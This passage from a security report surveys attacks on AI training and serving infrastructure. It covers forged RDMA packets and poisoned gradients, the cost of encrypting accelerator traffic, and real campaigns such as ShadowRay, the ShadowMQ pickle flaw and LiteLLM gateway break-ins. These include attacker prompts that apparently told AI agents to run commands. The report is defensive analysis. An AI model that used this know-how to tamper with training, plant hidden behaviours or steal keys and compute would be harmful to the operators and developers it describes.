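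Encryption hardware is now easier to find, but it remains an optional extra. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes it as common in modern network cards, which run at up to 800 gigabits a second. Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues (2026), in *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, write that RDMA still has no built-in encryption or authentication, and that the cards with encryption are expensive and tie the buyer to one vendor. Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues (2025), in *RoCE BALBOA*, warn that the Ethernet version of RDMA exposes packets' headers and contents.

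These recent papers are good evidence that the protocol itself is still open to attack, but weaker evidence about current network cards, because none of them tests whether new cards still issue predictable keys.

### How operators separate tenants

Most of a cluster's other defences restrict which machines can send packets to each other, so that one customer can't reach another customer's servers.

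| Measure | How it works | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand partitions | Each port has a list of partition keys, and the card drops packets that carry any other key | Traffic between tenants in different partitions | Attacks between machines in the same partition |
| Virtual networks on Ethernet | Switches or network cards label each tenant's packets and deliver them only within that tenant's network | Traffic between tenants | Attacks within one tenant's network |
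| Virtual network cards | Each tenant on a server gets a separate share of the physical card | Copying a neighbour's connection | Slowdowns and side channels from the shared hardware |
| Protection domains and short-lived rkeys | The card ties each key to particular connections and a limited time | Using another client's key, or an old one | Eavesdropping on the network |
| A separate physical network for each tenant | Tenants share no switches or cables | Attacks from other tenants over the network | A compromised server or switch in the tenant's own cluster |

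A partition key or network label travels unencrypted in every packet, so it only protects traffic if the attacker can't change which labels their machine may use. The temporary address change in *NeVerMore* is a reason not to trust the settings on a network card when the attacker controls its server. Checks in the switches are safer because an intruder on a server has no direct control over them. If the operator has set a management key, InfiniBand ports can also require it before they accept new settings, which should make a change like the one in *NeVerMore* harder.

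Besides checking labels, programmable switches can check whether a packet entered the network where its supposed sender connects. Xing and colleagues built a system that does this, so the switch can reject a packet forged by another server. The system needs no change to the network cards or the operating system, and transfers ran at the normal speed of RDMA. It can't detect one user of a server taking up all the network card's connections, because that produces no traffic on the network. Taranov and colleagues add that it can't distinguish the congestion warnings they forged from real ones.

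All these measures separate tenants, or clients of a shared service, from one another. The machines in a training run belong to a single tenant and have to communicate constantly, so the measures do little to contain an intruder who is already inside one machine. An operator can still separate the run's machines from those used for other work, such as testing or serving the public.

### Does a private network need encryption?

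Operators have reasonable grounds for leaving this traffic unencrypted. RDMA comes from supercomputing, where one organisation typically owns the machines and decides who may use them, and Zhu and colleagues consider RDMA's key system suitable for such trusted clusters. Training clusters are often similar. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) observe in *CloakLM* that they tend to be purpose-built and more tightly controlled than the machines that serve models to users. The operator also controls who can enter the building. Encryption also slows training, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found a typical slowdown of about 10 to 13% from encrypting the traffic between eight of these GPUs.

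This argument relies on every machine on the network being trustworthy. A large cluster has thousands of servers, usually running much the same software, so one flaw could let an intruder into many of them. Jain and colleagues give the example of the XZ Utils backdoor, malicious code hidden in a widely used compression package. The assumption is even weaker in a rented cluster, because the cloud company runs the switches and other customers' traffic may pass through them. Google and Yahoo also seem to have considered their private links safe before the reports of government wiretaps in 2013.

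Confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data encrypted and isolated from the machine's operator during processing, protects only some of the traffic between machines. On NVIDIA's systems, it can encrypt the NVLink connections within a rack, but Jain and colleagues note that it does not cover InfiniBand or Ethernet traffic between racks. The operator has to encrypt that traffic separately.

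Encryption would not help much against an intruder who controls a server in the run, because that server has the keys to its own connections. If the server holds a full replica of the model, it also receives the complete gradient at every update, and the intruder can add false numbers to its contribution without forging any packets. Encryption is more useful against anyone else who can reach the network, including other tenants, someone who controls a switch, and an intruder on a machine outside the run. If the run divides the model among servers and each pair has its own encryption key, encryption also makes it harder for an intruder on one server to collect the parts on the others.

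Operators of a private network can worry less about eavesdropping, but their traffic still needs some protection. Authentication may be more urgent than encryption, because the attack that researchers have demonstrated from another server is forging packets. A network card could reject forged packets without encrypting anything.

### What an intruder could gain

Someone who could read gradients might learn about the training text. The survey *LLM Security* (2025) describes a method in which an attacker starts with made-up data, calculates its gradient and keeps adjusting the data until the gradient matches the stolen one. The made-up data should then resemble the original. The attack is presumably much harder in a large run, where one gradient combines the effects of millions of tokens.

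Reading an accelerator's memory could expose the model's weights. The attacker would get raw bytes with nothing to show which part of the model they belong to, but reassembling them may not be very hard. Jain and colleagues copied GPU memory through the server's internal PCIe connections and rebuilt models of up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours. They assumed that the attacker knew the model's design and had one correct answer to test against. When they scattered the weights around the memory, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. Their experiment did not use RDMA, but someone who read that memory over the network would also have to work out where the bytes belong.

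An intruder who alters gradients can easily disrupt training but would find it hard to control the resulting model. An RDMA packet carries at most 4,096 bytes, or 2,048 gradient values at two bytes each. In the earlier example with 70 billion parameters and eight replicas, each replica sends about 60 million packets per update, so one forged packet would affect a tiny part of the total. But in bfloat16, a common two-byte format, changing a single bit can turn 0.01 into about 3 × 10^36. If that number entered the first phase of an all-reduce, it would reach every replica. Many training programs limit the size of an update or skip implausible ones, so a single forgery might waste only one step. Repeated forgeries could stall the run while engineers looked for a faulty chip.

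Planting a hidden behaviour would take much more precision. The attacker would have to work out which small changes push the weights in the right direction, which probably requires a recent copy of the model. They would then have to make those changes over many updates without being noticed. Changing a checkpoint, or the weights as a server loads them, looks easier because the attacker only has to do it once. A digital signature on the file would reveal either change if the attacker can't sign files and the server checks the weights after they arrive.

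Experiments have tested false gradients on language models, but the gradients came from dishonest participants, not forged network traffic. In *SENTINEL* (2026), malicious workers made up 37.5% of each pipeline stage and sent false activations or gradients during the training of small Llama-3 models. With checks on what the workers sent, the models were about as accurate as those trained without an attack. The malicious workers were part of the run from the start, so they didn't need to break into an RDMA connection.

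No published study appears to have attacked a real language-model training run through RDMA. The demonstrations used test programs and storage software, and the fastest sequence-number guessing was done on a 25-gigabit card, whereas the ports in Lablup's training cluster run at 400 gigabits. A busy training link could be harder to attack. If one connection filled a 400-gigabit link with full-sized packets, it would use all 16.8 million sequence numbers in about 1.4 seconds, so the number would change as fast as an attacker could guess. But training traffic comes in bursts, and the sequence number doesn't change between them.

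## What does it cost to encrypt traffic between accelerators?

If the network cards authenticated their traffic, they would reject the packets that Taranov and colleagues forged from another server. Encryption would also stop eavesdroppers from reading the traffic. Published measurements of the slowdown range from almost none to 81.8-fold. Most of the difference comes from the encryption hardware, the message size and the surrounding software.

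### How authenticated encryption works

Encryption on its own hides data but doesn't stop anyone from changing it. Authenticated encryption adds a tag, a short code that reveals any change. Fast networks mostly use a method called AES-GCM, in which sender and receiver share a secret key:

1. The sender chooses a number that it has never used with this key, called a nonce.
2. From the key and the nonce, it generates a stream of random-looking bits.
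3. It combines the stream with the data, which makes the data unreadable.
4. It calculates a tag, usually 16 bytes long, from the key, the encrypted data and any headers that need protection.
5. The receiver calculates the tag again and discards the message if the two differ. Otherwise it generates the same stream and recovers the data.

The sender can generate the keystream before the data is ready, so dedicated circuits can encrypt it with almost no added delay. The authentication tag is harder to compute quickly because each step depends on the one before. *A High-Throughput AES-GCM Implementation on GPUs* (2026) found that, in ordinary GPU software, adding tags made the cryptography 1.72 to 4.89 times slower than encryption alone.

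Encrypting traffic between accelerators should take only a small share of a chip's resources if dedicated circuits do it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives a rough estimate for NVIDIA's H100, whose NVLink connections carry 900 gigabytes a second. If encryption takes 75 operations per byte, encrypting all of that traffic would take about 3% of the chip's 1.98 quadrillion operations a second, or a similar share of its energy or board space.

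### Where encryption can sit

MACsec encrypts the traffic on each cable separately. This protects against someone who taps a cable, but every switch decrypts the traffic before passing it on, so an intruder who controls a switch can read the traffic passing through it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI*, an article that promotes the chip designer Rambus, recommends combining MACsec with end-to-end protection.

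End-to-end encryption runs in the network cards, and the switches forward packets they can't decrypt. IPsec and PSP, a protocol published by Google, both work this way. The protection ends at the card, so the server's operating system can still read the data. Confidential computing extends the protection to the processor and the accelerators.

A programmable switch could also encrypt traffic for servers whose network cards can't. Bångsbo and colleagues built one, but it had to pass each packet through its circuits ten times for every 16 bytes of data. It reached 1.9 gigabits a second, compared with 37.2 for unencrypted RDMA between the same servers. It also used a simple form of encryption that turns identical blocks of data into identical ciphertext, and it added no authentication tags, so it could not detect tampering.

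### Ultra Ethernet's security layer

Ultra Ethernet is a new standard for scale-out networks, developed by a consortium of more than 100 companies. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations*, by its designers Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues (2025), describes an optional end-to-end security layer called TSS. The paper lists ReDMArk and sRDMA, both co-written by Torsten Hoefler, among the inspirations for TSS.

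With TSS, a management program groups network cards into secure domains and gives every card in a domain the same key. Cards outside the domain can't read its traffic or forge packets in it. An operator can give each training run its own domain or let several runs share one. Cards can derive a separate key for each sender from the shared key, so they don't have to store thousands of keys. But an attacker who extracted the shared key from one card could presumably read all of the domain's traffic and impersonate any member.

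TSS normally uses AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. Each packet carries a 16-byte tag and an 8-byte counter that helps prevent nonces from repeating. The tag and counter add about 0.6% to a packet with 4,096 bytes of data.

Hoefler and colleagues estimate that a key is safe for between 2^27 and 2^34.5 packets, depending on the security assumptions. A sender that filled a 400-gigabit link with 4,096-byte packets would reach the lower limit in about 11 seconds and the upper one in 33 minutes. Cards can therefore derive new keys automatically as the counter rises. When the management program replaces the shared key, the cards hold both the old and new keys so that traffic doesn't stop.

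Tags don't prevent replay attacks, in which an attacker records a packet and resends it, because the copy still has a valid tag. TSS uses sequence numbers to reject these copies. Cards must close and reopen a connection after two billion packets, before old sequence numbers could become valid again. A new connection must also start from a number that no old recording matches. The receiver can choose one at random, which adds a round trip, or keep track of the numbers that earlier connections used.

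Switches don't have the key, but they can read the addresses, which they need to route packets. Rambus, which sells circuit designs for TSS, says operators can leave some other headers readable for inspection and debugging. Switches can also mark packets to warn of congestion, or cut the data off packets they would otherwise drop. TSS does not authenticate these changes, so an intruder who controlled a switch could still slow a training run with false congestion warnings.

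It is unclear whether anyone uses TSS yet. Broadcom (2026) lists it with MACsec and PSP as a security option for Ethernet in a presentation. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium says Broadcom's 800-gigabit Thor Ultra card fully complies with the standard and can encrypt at full speed, but the encryption it mentions is PSP. Because TSS is optional, a compliant card need not include it. No large operator appears to have publicly reported using TSS for training.

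### Confidential computing and attestation

A customer who rents servers may also want protection from the cloud company. In confidential computing, the customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with keys that the server's operating system never receives. The GPU blocks outside access to its own memory and encrypts the data it exchanges with the processor.

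Before handing over any secrets, the customer needs evidence that the hardware is in this protected state. Providing that evidence is called attestation. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, each of the company's GPUs has a built-in private signing key that no software can read. The GPU uses this key to sign a report on its own state, and the CPU supplies measurements of the virtual machine. A remote service compares both with known good values. If they match, the customer can send the key that decrypts the model's weights. Someone who copies the encrypted weights therefore can't run them on a machine that fails the check. Attestation usually happens once, at startup, so it doesn't delay individual requests.

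NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, does not encrypt NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that H100s therefore had to communicate through the host to keep their traffic protected. NVIDIA then added a mode that gives one customer all eight GPUs in a server and treats the links between them as safe. The next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt NVLink among up to eight GPUs, although NVIDIA's release notes for an earlier driver list confidential computing on Blackwell only for single GPUs. NVIDIA says the current Rubin generation extends NVLink encryption to a whole rack of 72 GPUs.

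Companies are starting to use these features to serve models. *OTRO* (2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google are putting together confidential services for language models. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also offers a version for developers of frontier models. VentureBeat cites a survey in which 18% of organisations had confidential computing in production and 57% were piloting it, but the survey covers many kinds of computing and provides little information about training.

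Customers still have to take some things on trust. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that a customer can't check the software that manages the NVLink switches or the routes it sets. Encryption should stop a compromised switch from reading the traffic, but the switch could still drop it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, say NVIDIA discloses too little for outsiders to judge whether the system would withstand attack. NVIDIA says its confidential containers do not cover attacks on availability, or network and storage security outside the protected hardware.

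### Why the first training estimate was so high

In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs before NVIDIA had released drivers for it. They emulated the encryption with their own GPU software, which encrypted, tagged and checked every message. On one H100, training times for language models differed by an average of 1.3% between the emulation and real confidential computing. But a test on one GPU involves no traffic between GPUs, so it could not measure the speed of NVIDIA's encrypted NVLink.

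The training used data parallelism with a ring all-reduce, which takes 2(n − 1) rounds among n GPUs. In each round, every GPU encrypts one message and decrypts another, so each GPU performs 4(n − 1) cryptographic operations per all-reduce, or 12 with four GPUs. The training software split the gradient into pieces so it could send some while calculating the rest. GPT-2-XL, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, needed 142 all-reduces per iteration, so each GPU performed 1,704 cryptographic operations per iteration.

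With four GPUs, an iteration took 8.68 times as long on average across six language and image models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. With eight GPUs, the figures rose to about 16 and 81.8. Splitting the gradient normally saves time by letting communication overlap with calculation, but here each extra message added the fixed overhead of encryption and checking.

Lee and colleagues then sent the gradient in larger pieces. This cut the number of transfers for GPT-2-XL from 145 to nine, while each transfer took only 1.6 times as long to protect. The total protection time therefore fell by 90%, and a four-GPU iteration took 3.03 times as long as without encryption. Doubling the maximum piece size again saved only one more transfer and made each one take much longer to protect, so the total protection time rose.

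### Training on GPUs with built-in encryption

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* tested real hardware, using one server with eight B200s. Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid, who wrote the paper, work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company. They ran each job twice on the same disks and GPUs, changing only the GPUs' confidential mode and the protection of the virtual machine.

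Encrypting the traffic made each training step of a 41-billion-parameter model 13% longer, increasing it from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds. A mixture-of-experts model of similar size took 11% longer. Asad and Grunseid give 10–13% as the typical slowdown, but a run that calculated in an 8-bit format took 24% longer. Lower precision speeds up the arithmetic but not the communication, which then takes up a larger share of each step.

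In a separate test of the links, the speed of an all-reduce on four GPUs fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes a second, a loss of 16%, although the paper's table lists 10%. The speed of an all-to-all, the exchange that sends tokens to experts, fell from 149 to 130 gigabytes a second, a loss of 13%, which the table also lists as 10%.

Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured larger slowdowns. They work for Tinfoil, which runs models for customers inside confidential hardware. They tested two ways of adapting an existing model: updating all its weights, and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They reported lost throughput, which the table converts to extra time to make the studies comparable.

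| Study | GPUs | Training job | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 4, emulated encryption | GPT-2-XL, default messages | 4,060% |
| Lee and colleagues | 4, emulated encryption | GPT-2-XL, larger messages | 203% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 13% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 41-billion-parameter model, 8-bit | 24% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 43-billion-parameter mixture of experts | 11% |
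| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 27% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 42% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s, NVLink unencrypted | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 22% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s, NVLink unencrypted | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 48% |

Hardware is probably the main reason the 2025 and 2026 results differ. Lee and colleagues' encryption competed with training for the GPU's general-purpose circuits, whereas Blackwell encrypts NVLink itself. Their GPT-2-XL run also processed only one passage per GPU at a time, which left very little computation to overlap with communication. The default message size was also suited to unencrypted links. Nobody has run the same job on both systems, so how much each factor contributes is unknown.

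The 2026 studies differ on what causes the remaining slowdown. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of it to encrypted communication between GPUs. But the H200s in Verma and Drean's tests don't encrypt NVLink traffic, and training on them still slowed considerably. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added 9 to 13 microseconds to each small exchange between H200s and 10 to 15 between B300s. They suspect a fixed setup delay in NVIDIA's firmware. Large transfers kept 89% of their speed on the B300s and 94% on the H200s. Encryption seems to explain only part of the slowdown, and better firmware might reduce the rest.

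Some of the overhead comes from treating the switches as untrusted. NVLink switches can normally add up the GPUs' numbers, so each GPU sends its data once and does less work. On Blackwell in confidential mode, the switches can't add the numbers because they can't read them, so the GPUs have to exchange data in a ring or tree instead.

### Serving models

Encryption can slow serving much less. When Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, encryption reduced throughput by about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four, with answers of 2,048 tokens. In a single series of tests on eight GPUs, the loss was 1.1% at that length but 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens. Encryption slows the large all-reduces used to process the prompt, and that delay is a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

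Poorly adapted software causes far larger losses. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 34 to 39% with a standard version of SGLang, a program for serving models, on a single GPU, where there is no traffic between accelerators. Normally the GPU starts on the next token while the previous one is still being copied to the processor. In confidential mode, the serving program has to wait for this copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. Moving the copy to a separate thread, together with other changes, cut the loss to about 1% or less in most tests on another model.

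Other results also depend on software. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s with vLLM, another serving program, without adapting it. The time between tokens rose by 118% for a single short request and by 49% for 32 long ones. Yin and Wang, who work for the confidential-computing company Phala, measured throughput losses of 13 to 27% with vLLM on B300s. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but its table shows throughput losses between 1.0% and 7.5%.

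All these measurements come from companies that sell confidential computing, so they have a reason to look for low figures, though they published some high ones too. Many of the results are from single runs, so differences of one or two percentage points don't mean much.

### Traffic between servers

None of these studies measured encrypted traffic between servers. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, the feature that lets a network card read GPU memory directly. The data has to go from the GPU to its server's processor, across the network to the second server's processor, and then to that server's GPU.

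Copying data between the processor and GPU could then become the bottleneck. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes a second for each GPU, while a 400-gigabit network port can carry 50. In the earlier example, each replica of a 70-billion-parameter model sends 245 gigabytes per update. With eight GPUs and eight ports, this takes at least 0.6 seconds at full network speed, but would take about 3.1 seconds if each GPU could copy only 10 gigabytes a second. Sending a 10.7-gigabyte KV cache from one GPU would take 1.1 seconds instead of 0.2. Better software could narrow the gap. Yin and Wang reached 34 to 40 gigabytes a second by running many processes at once.

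Large services often send a KV cache with every request. The closest measurement of this under confidential computing is Yin and Wang's test, which restored saved caches from a server's main memory to its GPU but did not send any between servers. The wait for the first token rose by 131%, but changing one scheduling setting cut the increase to 2%.

A new standard, TDISP, should remove the detour by letting a confidential virtual machine treat the GPU and the network card as trusted devices, but the system Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it. Rubin's larger protected area could also help, because a KV cache that stays within the rack can travel over encrypted NVLink.

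A developer that controls its own servers could leave confidential mode off and encrypt only in the network cards. The cards could then still read GPU memory directly, but encrypting only there would not stop an intruder on one of the run's servers. The slowdown should be small if the cards encrypt at full speed, as the Ultra Ethernet Consortium says Thor Ultra does, but no published test appears to have measured it on a large training run.

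## How do attackers get in through AI software that listens on the network?

Encryption protects data as it moves between programs, but it doesn't help if the receiving program runs commands for anyone who connects. Much of the software for training and serving language models has worked this way, because its developers expected it to run on private networks. Attackers have used this weakness to break into AI systems, mostly to steal access keys and computing time.

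### Why AI software accepts connections

A program that accepts connections listens on a port, a numbered entry point on its machine. An ordinary website needs only one or two open ports, but an AI cluster needs many more because its programs run on many machines and have to coordinate. A scheduler listens for jobs to run, workers for messages from one another, cache servers for requests to read saved KV caches, and a gateway for users' prompts.

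A program's settings determine whether it accepts connections only from its own machine or from any machine that can reach it, which may mean the whole internet if no firewall blocks them. Ollama, a popular program for running downloaded models, accepts only local connections by default. According to SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, changing one setting is enough to open it to the internet.

Many AI tools don't require a password or token from whoever connects unless the operator sets that up. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, names Ollama, the agent-building tools Flowise and Langflow, and the databases ChromaDB and Milvus as examples. Ray, a widely used open-source program that spreads work across a cluster, also had no login of its own for years. Google Cloud warned that anyone who could send a request to a Ray cluster's main machine could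 run any code there. Because Ray is built to run code, an attacker doesn't have to find a bug.

### How received data can run code

A program sends data to another machine as a series of bytes, and the receiving program rebuilds the data from them in a step called deserialisation. Some formats, such as JSON, can only describe simple data like numbers, text and lists. Python's pickle format can reproduce almost any object, including objects that need code to run while they are rebuilt. A pickle message can therefore contain instructions that the receiver runs before it can inspect the result. If a program accepts pickle messages from strangers, an attacker can use one to run commands on its machine.

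Oligo Security, which sells software for monitoring running programs, found this flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. Llama Stack used ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between programs. One of the library's functions receives a message and unpickles it in one step, and Llama Stack used it on a connection that didn't verify the sender.

Oligo then found nearly identical code in four other programs that run models for users: vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Microsoft's research program Sarathi-Serve had the flaw too. Oligo called the pattern ShadowMQ and concluded that it had spread partly because developers copied one another's files. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server's developers borrowed from both. The Hacker News (2025) traces the flaw in all these programs to Meta's code, but Oligo's examples of copying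 start with vLLM.

Copying makes a flaw like this harder to remove, because correcting the original doesn't correct the copies. Each project had to make its own repair:

| Program | Response | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON | October 2024 |
| vLLM | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default | May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that the sender knows a secret key | May 2025 |
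| Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format | June 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes | As of November 2025 |
| Sarathi-Serve | No fix | As of November 2025 |

Oligo demonstrated the attack on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but did not describe any criminals using it. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working model servers. That total is a poor measure of how many model servers were vulnerable, because the search looked for the greeting that any ZeroMQ program sends, and ZeroMQ has many uses outside AI.

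### ShadowRay

In March 2024 Oligo reported a large-scale campaign against Ray, which it named ShadowRay and called the first known attack on AI workloads in the wild. Thousands of Ray servers were open to the internet, and attackers were using them to mine cryptocurrency and steal data, passwords and access keys.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), a report for Oligo, describes a different group that was attacking Ray in November 2025 and may have started as early as September 2024. The attackers first sent Ray servers a small job that made each one contact a website they were watching, which showed them which servers would run their code. They then submitted jobs that used Ray's scheduler to install their software on every machine in a cluster.

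Most of the software that attackers installed on the Ray clusters mined cryptocurrency. It used only about 60% of the available processors to make the owners less likely to notice, and it hid its GPU use from Ray's dashboard. It also shut down miners that rival criminals had installed. The attackers used some clusters to flood other websites with traffic and to search for more Ray servers. One cluster had thousands of machines and would have cost more than $3 million a year to rent.

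Removing the attackers' accounts did little to stop them. GitLab, where they kept their software, closed their account on 5 November, and five days later they were using GitHub. When GitHub closed that account on 17 November, they opened another within two hours.

The attackers also stole database passwords, and the machines they controlled held cloud access keys, source code and private AI models. One server had access to a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of a company's code, models and datasets. Wiz lists models and datasets among the things the attackers stole, but Lumelsky and Elbaz, the Oligo researchers who investigated the servers, say only that the attackers could have stolen the models. The theft of models is therefore possible but unproven. Neither Oligo nor Wiz says that any of the models came from a frontier developer.

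Ray's developers did not regard the missing login as a vulnerability, so they released no fix, and operators who kept Ray up to date remained just as exposed. Ray's documentation says that security "must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster" and that Ray is designed for a safe network and trusted code. This is a reasonable position for a program built to run whatever code its users send, and a correctly configured firewall would have kept these attackers out. But many operators didn't follow the advice, and the number of exposed servers rose from a few thousand to more than 200,000 in under two years.

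Three days after Oligo's report, Ray's developer, Anyscale, announced a built-in login. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) acknowledged that anyone with network access to the dashboard had been able to interact with the cluster. The new version can require a secret token, but Ray's instructions suggest that administrators still have to turn this on.

### Break-ins at AI gateways

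Companies that use models from several providers often run their own gateway between their systems and the models. LiteLLM is the most popular open-source gateway, and *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that about a third of the cloud environments in Wiz's data contain it. A LiteLLM gateway can hold the company's access keys for every provider, and it handles every prompt and answer between the company and the models. It normally has no copy of the providers' weights.

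Microsoft (2026) described three break-ins at companies running AI software, one of them through LiteLLM. In that break-in, the attackers probably combined two flaws. One let a logged-in user run commands through a feature for testing connections to outside tools, and the other, in a web library, could let an attacker skip the login. The attackers copied the provider keys, LiteLLM's master key and a database password from the running gateway. With the password, they copied the database's list of models and the keys LiteLLM had issued to its users. They also installed a cryptocurrency miner and left themselves a way back in.

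The second target was RAGFlow, which lets language models search a company's documents. Microsoft could not tell which flaw the attackers had used. The attackers altered the program to send them a copy of any provider key that someone entered, but they did not install a miner. If the company had replaced its keys without first cleaning the server, the attackers would have received the new keys too.

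The third was Kestra, which runs automated sequences of tasks. The attackers probably bypassed its login, then created a task that ran their own commands. Kestra had access to the system that managed other programs on the same machine, so the attackers could read those programs' settings, where operators often keep passwords. They installed a miner here too.

Microsoft recommends keeping gateways' administration pages off the internet and storing provider keys in a separate, protected system. It also suggests giving each team its own key with a spending limit, which would cap the bill after a theft.

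Criminals use stolen keys to run models at the owner's expense, or sell the access to others. Security companies call this LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims with fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands. Some attackers ignore the models and use the server to mine cryptocurrency. In June 2026 the security company Darktrace found this happening on a LiteLLM gateway that had access to models on Amazon's cloud, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

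Researchers learn about such attackers partly by running honeypots, decoy servers that appear vulnerable. Pillar Security's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day, Techzine reported. An organised business ran the campaign, finding open AI servers, checking that they worked and selling access to them. Operators have very little time to install updates. Decoys run by Zenity Labs received hundreds of attempts to exploit a LiteLLM flaw on the day its developers released the fix, according to Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026).

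Some attackers know the software well. On Wiz's decoys, they read LiteLLM's master key directly from the program's memory and asked the gateway which model it was connected to. They also tried to get in through models by sending prompts that apparently told AI agents to run a command. The command contacted a server the attackers were watching, so they could see whether it had worked. Wiz inferred the prompts' content from the commands the agents ran, because it did not capture the prompts themselves.

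### How many AI servers are open to the internet?

Several surveys have tried to count exposed AI software, including Ray, Ollama, LiteLLM and OpenWebUI, a chat interface that people install on their own servers. Researchers at Cybernews looked for copies of OpenWebUI with no login, according to TechRadar's *Multiple OpenWebUI AI servers infected with cryptominers and infostealers*.

| Software | Survey | Method | Result |
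|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | SentinelOne and Censys, 293 days in 2025 | Repeated scans of the internet | 175,108 servers in 130 countries, with a persistent core of 23,000 |
| Ray | Lumelsky and Elbaz, November 2025 | Search of Shodan, an index of internet-connected devices | More than 200,000 servers, including some decoys |
| LiteLLM | Shriki, published September 2026 | Scan for gateways that accepted a default key or no key | 9.6% of 3,074 gateways |
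| OpenWebUI | Cybernews, reported by TechRadar | Search for servers with no login | 98 servers, of which 45 were compromised and 33 more showed signs of it |

The LiteLLM survey gives the clearest evidence of danger because it counted about 295 gateways that would let a stranger in as an administrator, who could then run commands on the server. Shriki separately found a flaw in how LiteLLM connects models to outside tools. The gateway treated an invalid login token as valid, so an attacker could use any tools the operator had made available to all users, such as a database search. LiteLLM's developers have fixed the flaw, but attackers have already exploited it.

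The larger counts are harder to interpret. SentinelOne saw 36% of its Ollama servers only once, and some computers may be counted several times because home internet addresses change. A Ray server that responds to a scan may have a login in front of it. The OpenWebUI sample has only 98 servers, but 78 were compromised or probably compromised, which suggests that attackers find open servers quickly.

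Most of the Ollama servers seem to run small models that anyone can download, so there is little reason to steal their weights. A stranger can still use the owner's hardware for free, for instance to write spam. SentinelOne is more worried about the 48% of servers that advertise tool-calling, the ability to use other software. That figure may overstate the danger, because a model can support tool-calling even if the owner hasn't connected any tools.

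Criminals search for the same servers. QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* (2026) describes malware that uses Shodan to find AI services and attacks them before other targets. According to The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026), the malware's operator claimed on its control panel to have 3,811 unique access keys for Amazon's cloud. The true number may be lower, since criminals have reasons to exaggerate.

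### Attacks beneath the operating system

Servers' baseboard management controllers also listen on a network. Their weaknesses, according to Guo and Tomlinson, include leaked passwords, insecure interfaces, and flaws that corrupt the controllers' memory or let an attacker move from the controller to the server.

An attacker could use the controller to replace a server's firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disks. Erasing a server would normally remove a cryptocurrency miner but might leave malicious firmware in place.

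Firmware is a particular problem for companies that rent out whole physical servers. A customer with full control of a machine might be able to alter its firmware before returning it, leaving the next customer with a compromised server. Cloud companies can reduce this risk by checking or reinstalling the firmware between customers.

To reach the controllers, an attacker would normally have to get into the separate management network first, perhaps with an administrator's stolen password. Guo and Tomlinson give no example of such an attack on an AI data centre. The attackers in the cases above did not need this route because they could get in through ordinary software.

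### What did the attackers take?

This section covers eight break-ins or campaigns, not counting the decoys: the two against Ray, Microsoft's three cases, the gateway that Darktrace investigated, the OpenWebUI servers and NadMesh. In seven of them, attackers stole credentials or tried to, and in six they stole computing time. None is known to have involved the theft of a frontier model's weights.

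This is partly because the attackers targeted gateways, which forward requests to models that run somewhere else. A provider key stolen from a gateway lets a thief use the model but not download it. Stolen cloud keys are more dangerous for a company that trains its own models, since they may give access to the storage that holds its checkpoints.

The cases are also a biased sample. Security companies find attackers on decoys, on their customers' machines and on servers that anyone can scan. Cryptocurrency mining software is fairly easy to notice because it uses so much computing power, but a spy who wanted a model would have no reason to install it. A developer might also fail to notice that its weights had been stolen, or choose not to announce it. The lack of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that no one has stolen a frontier model this way.

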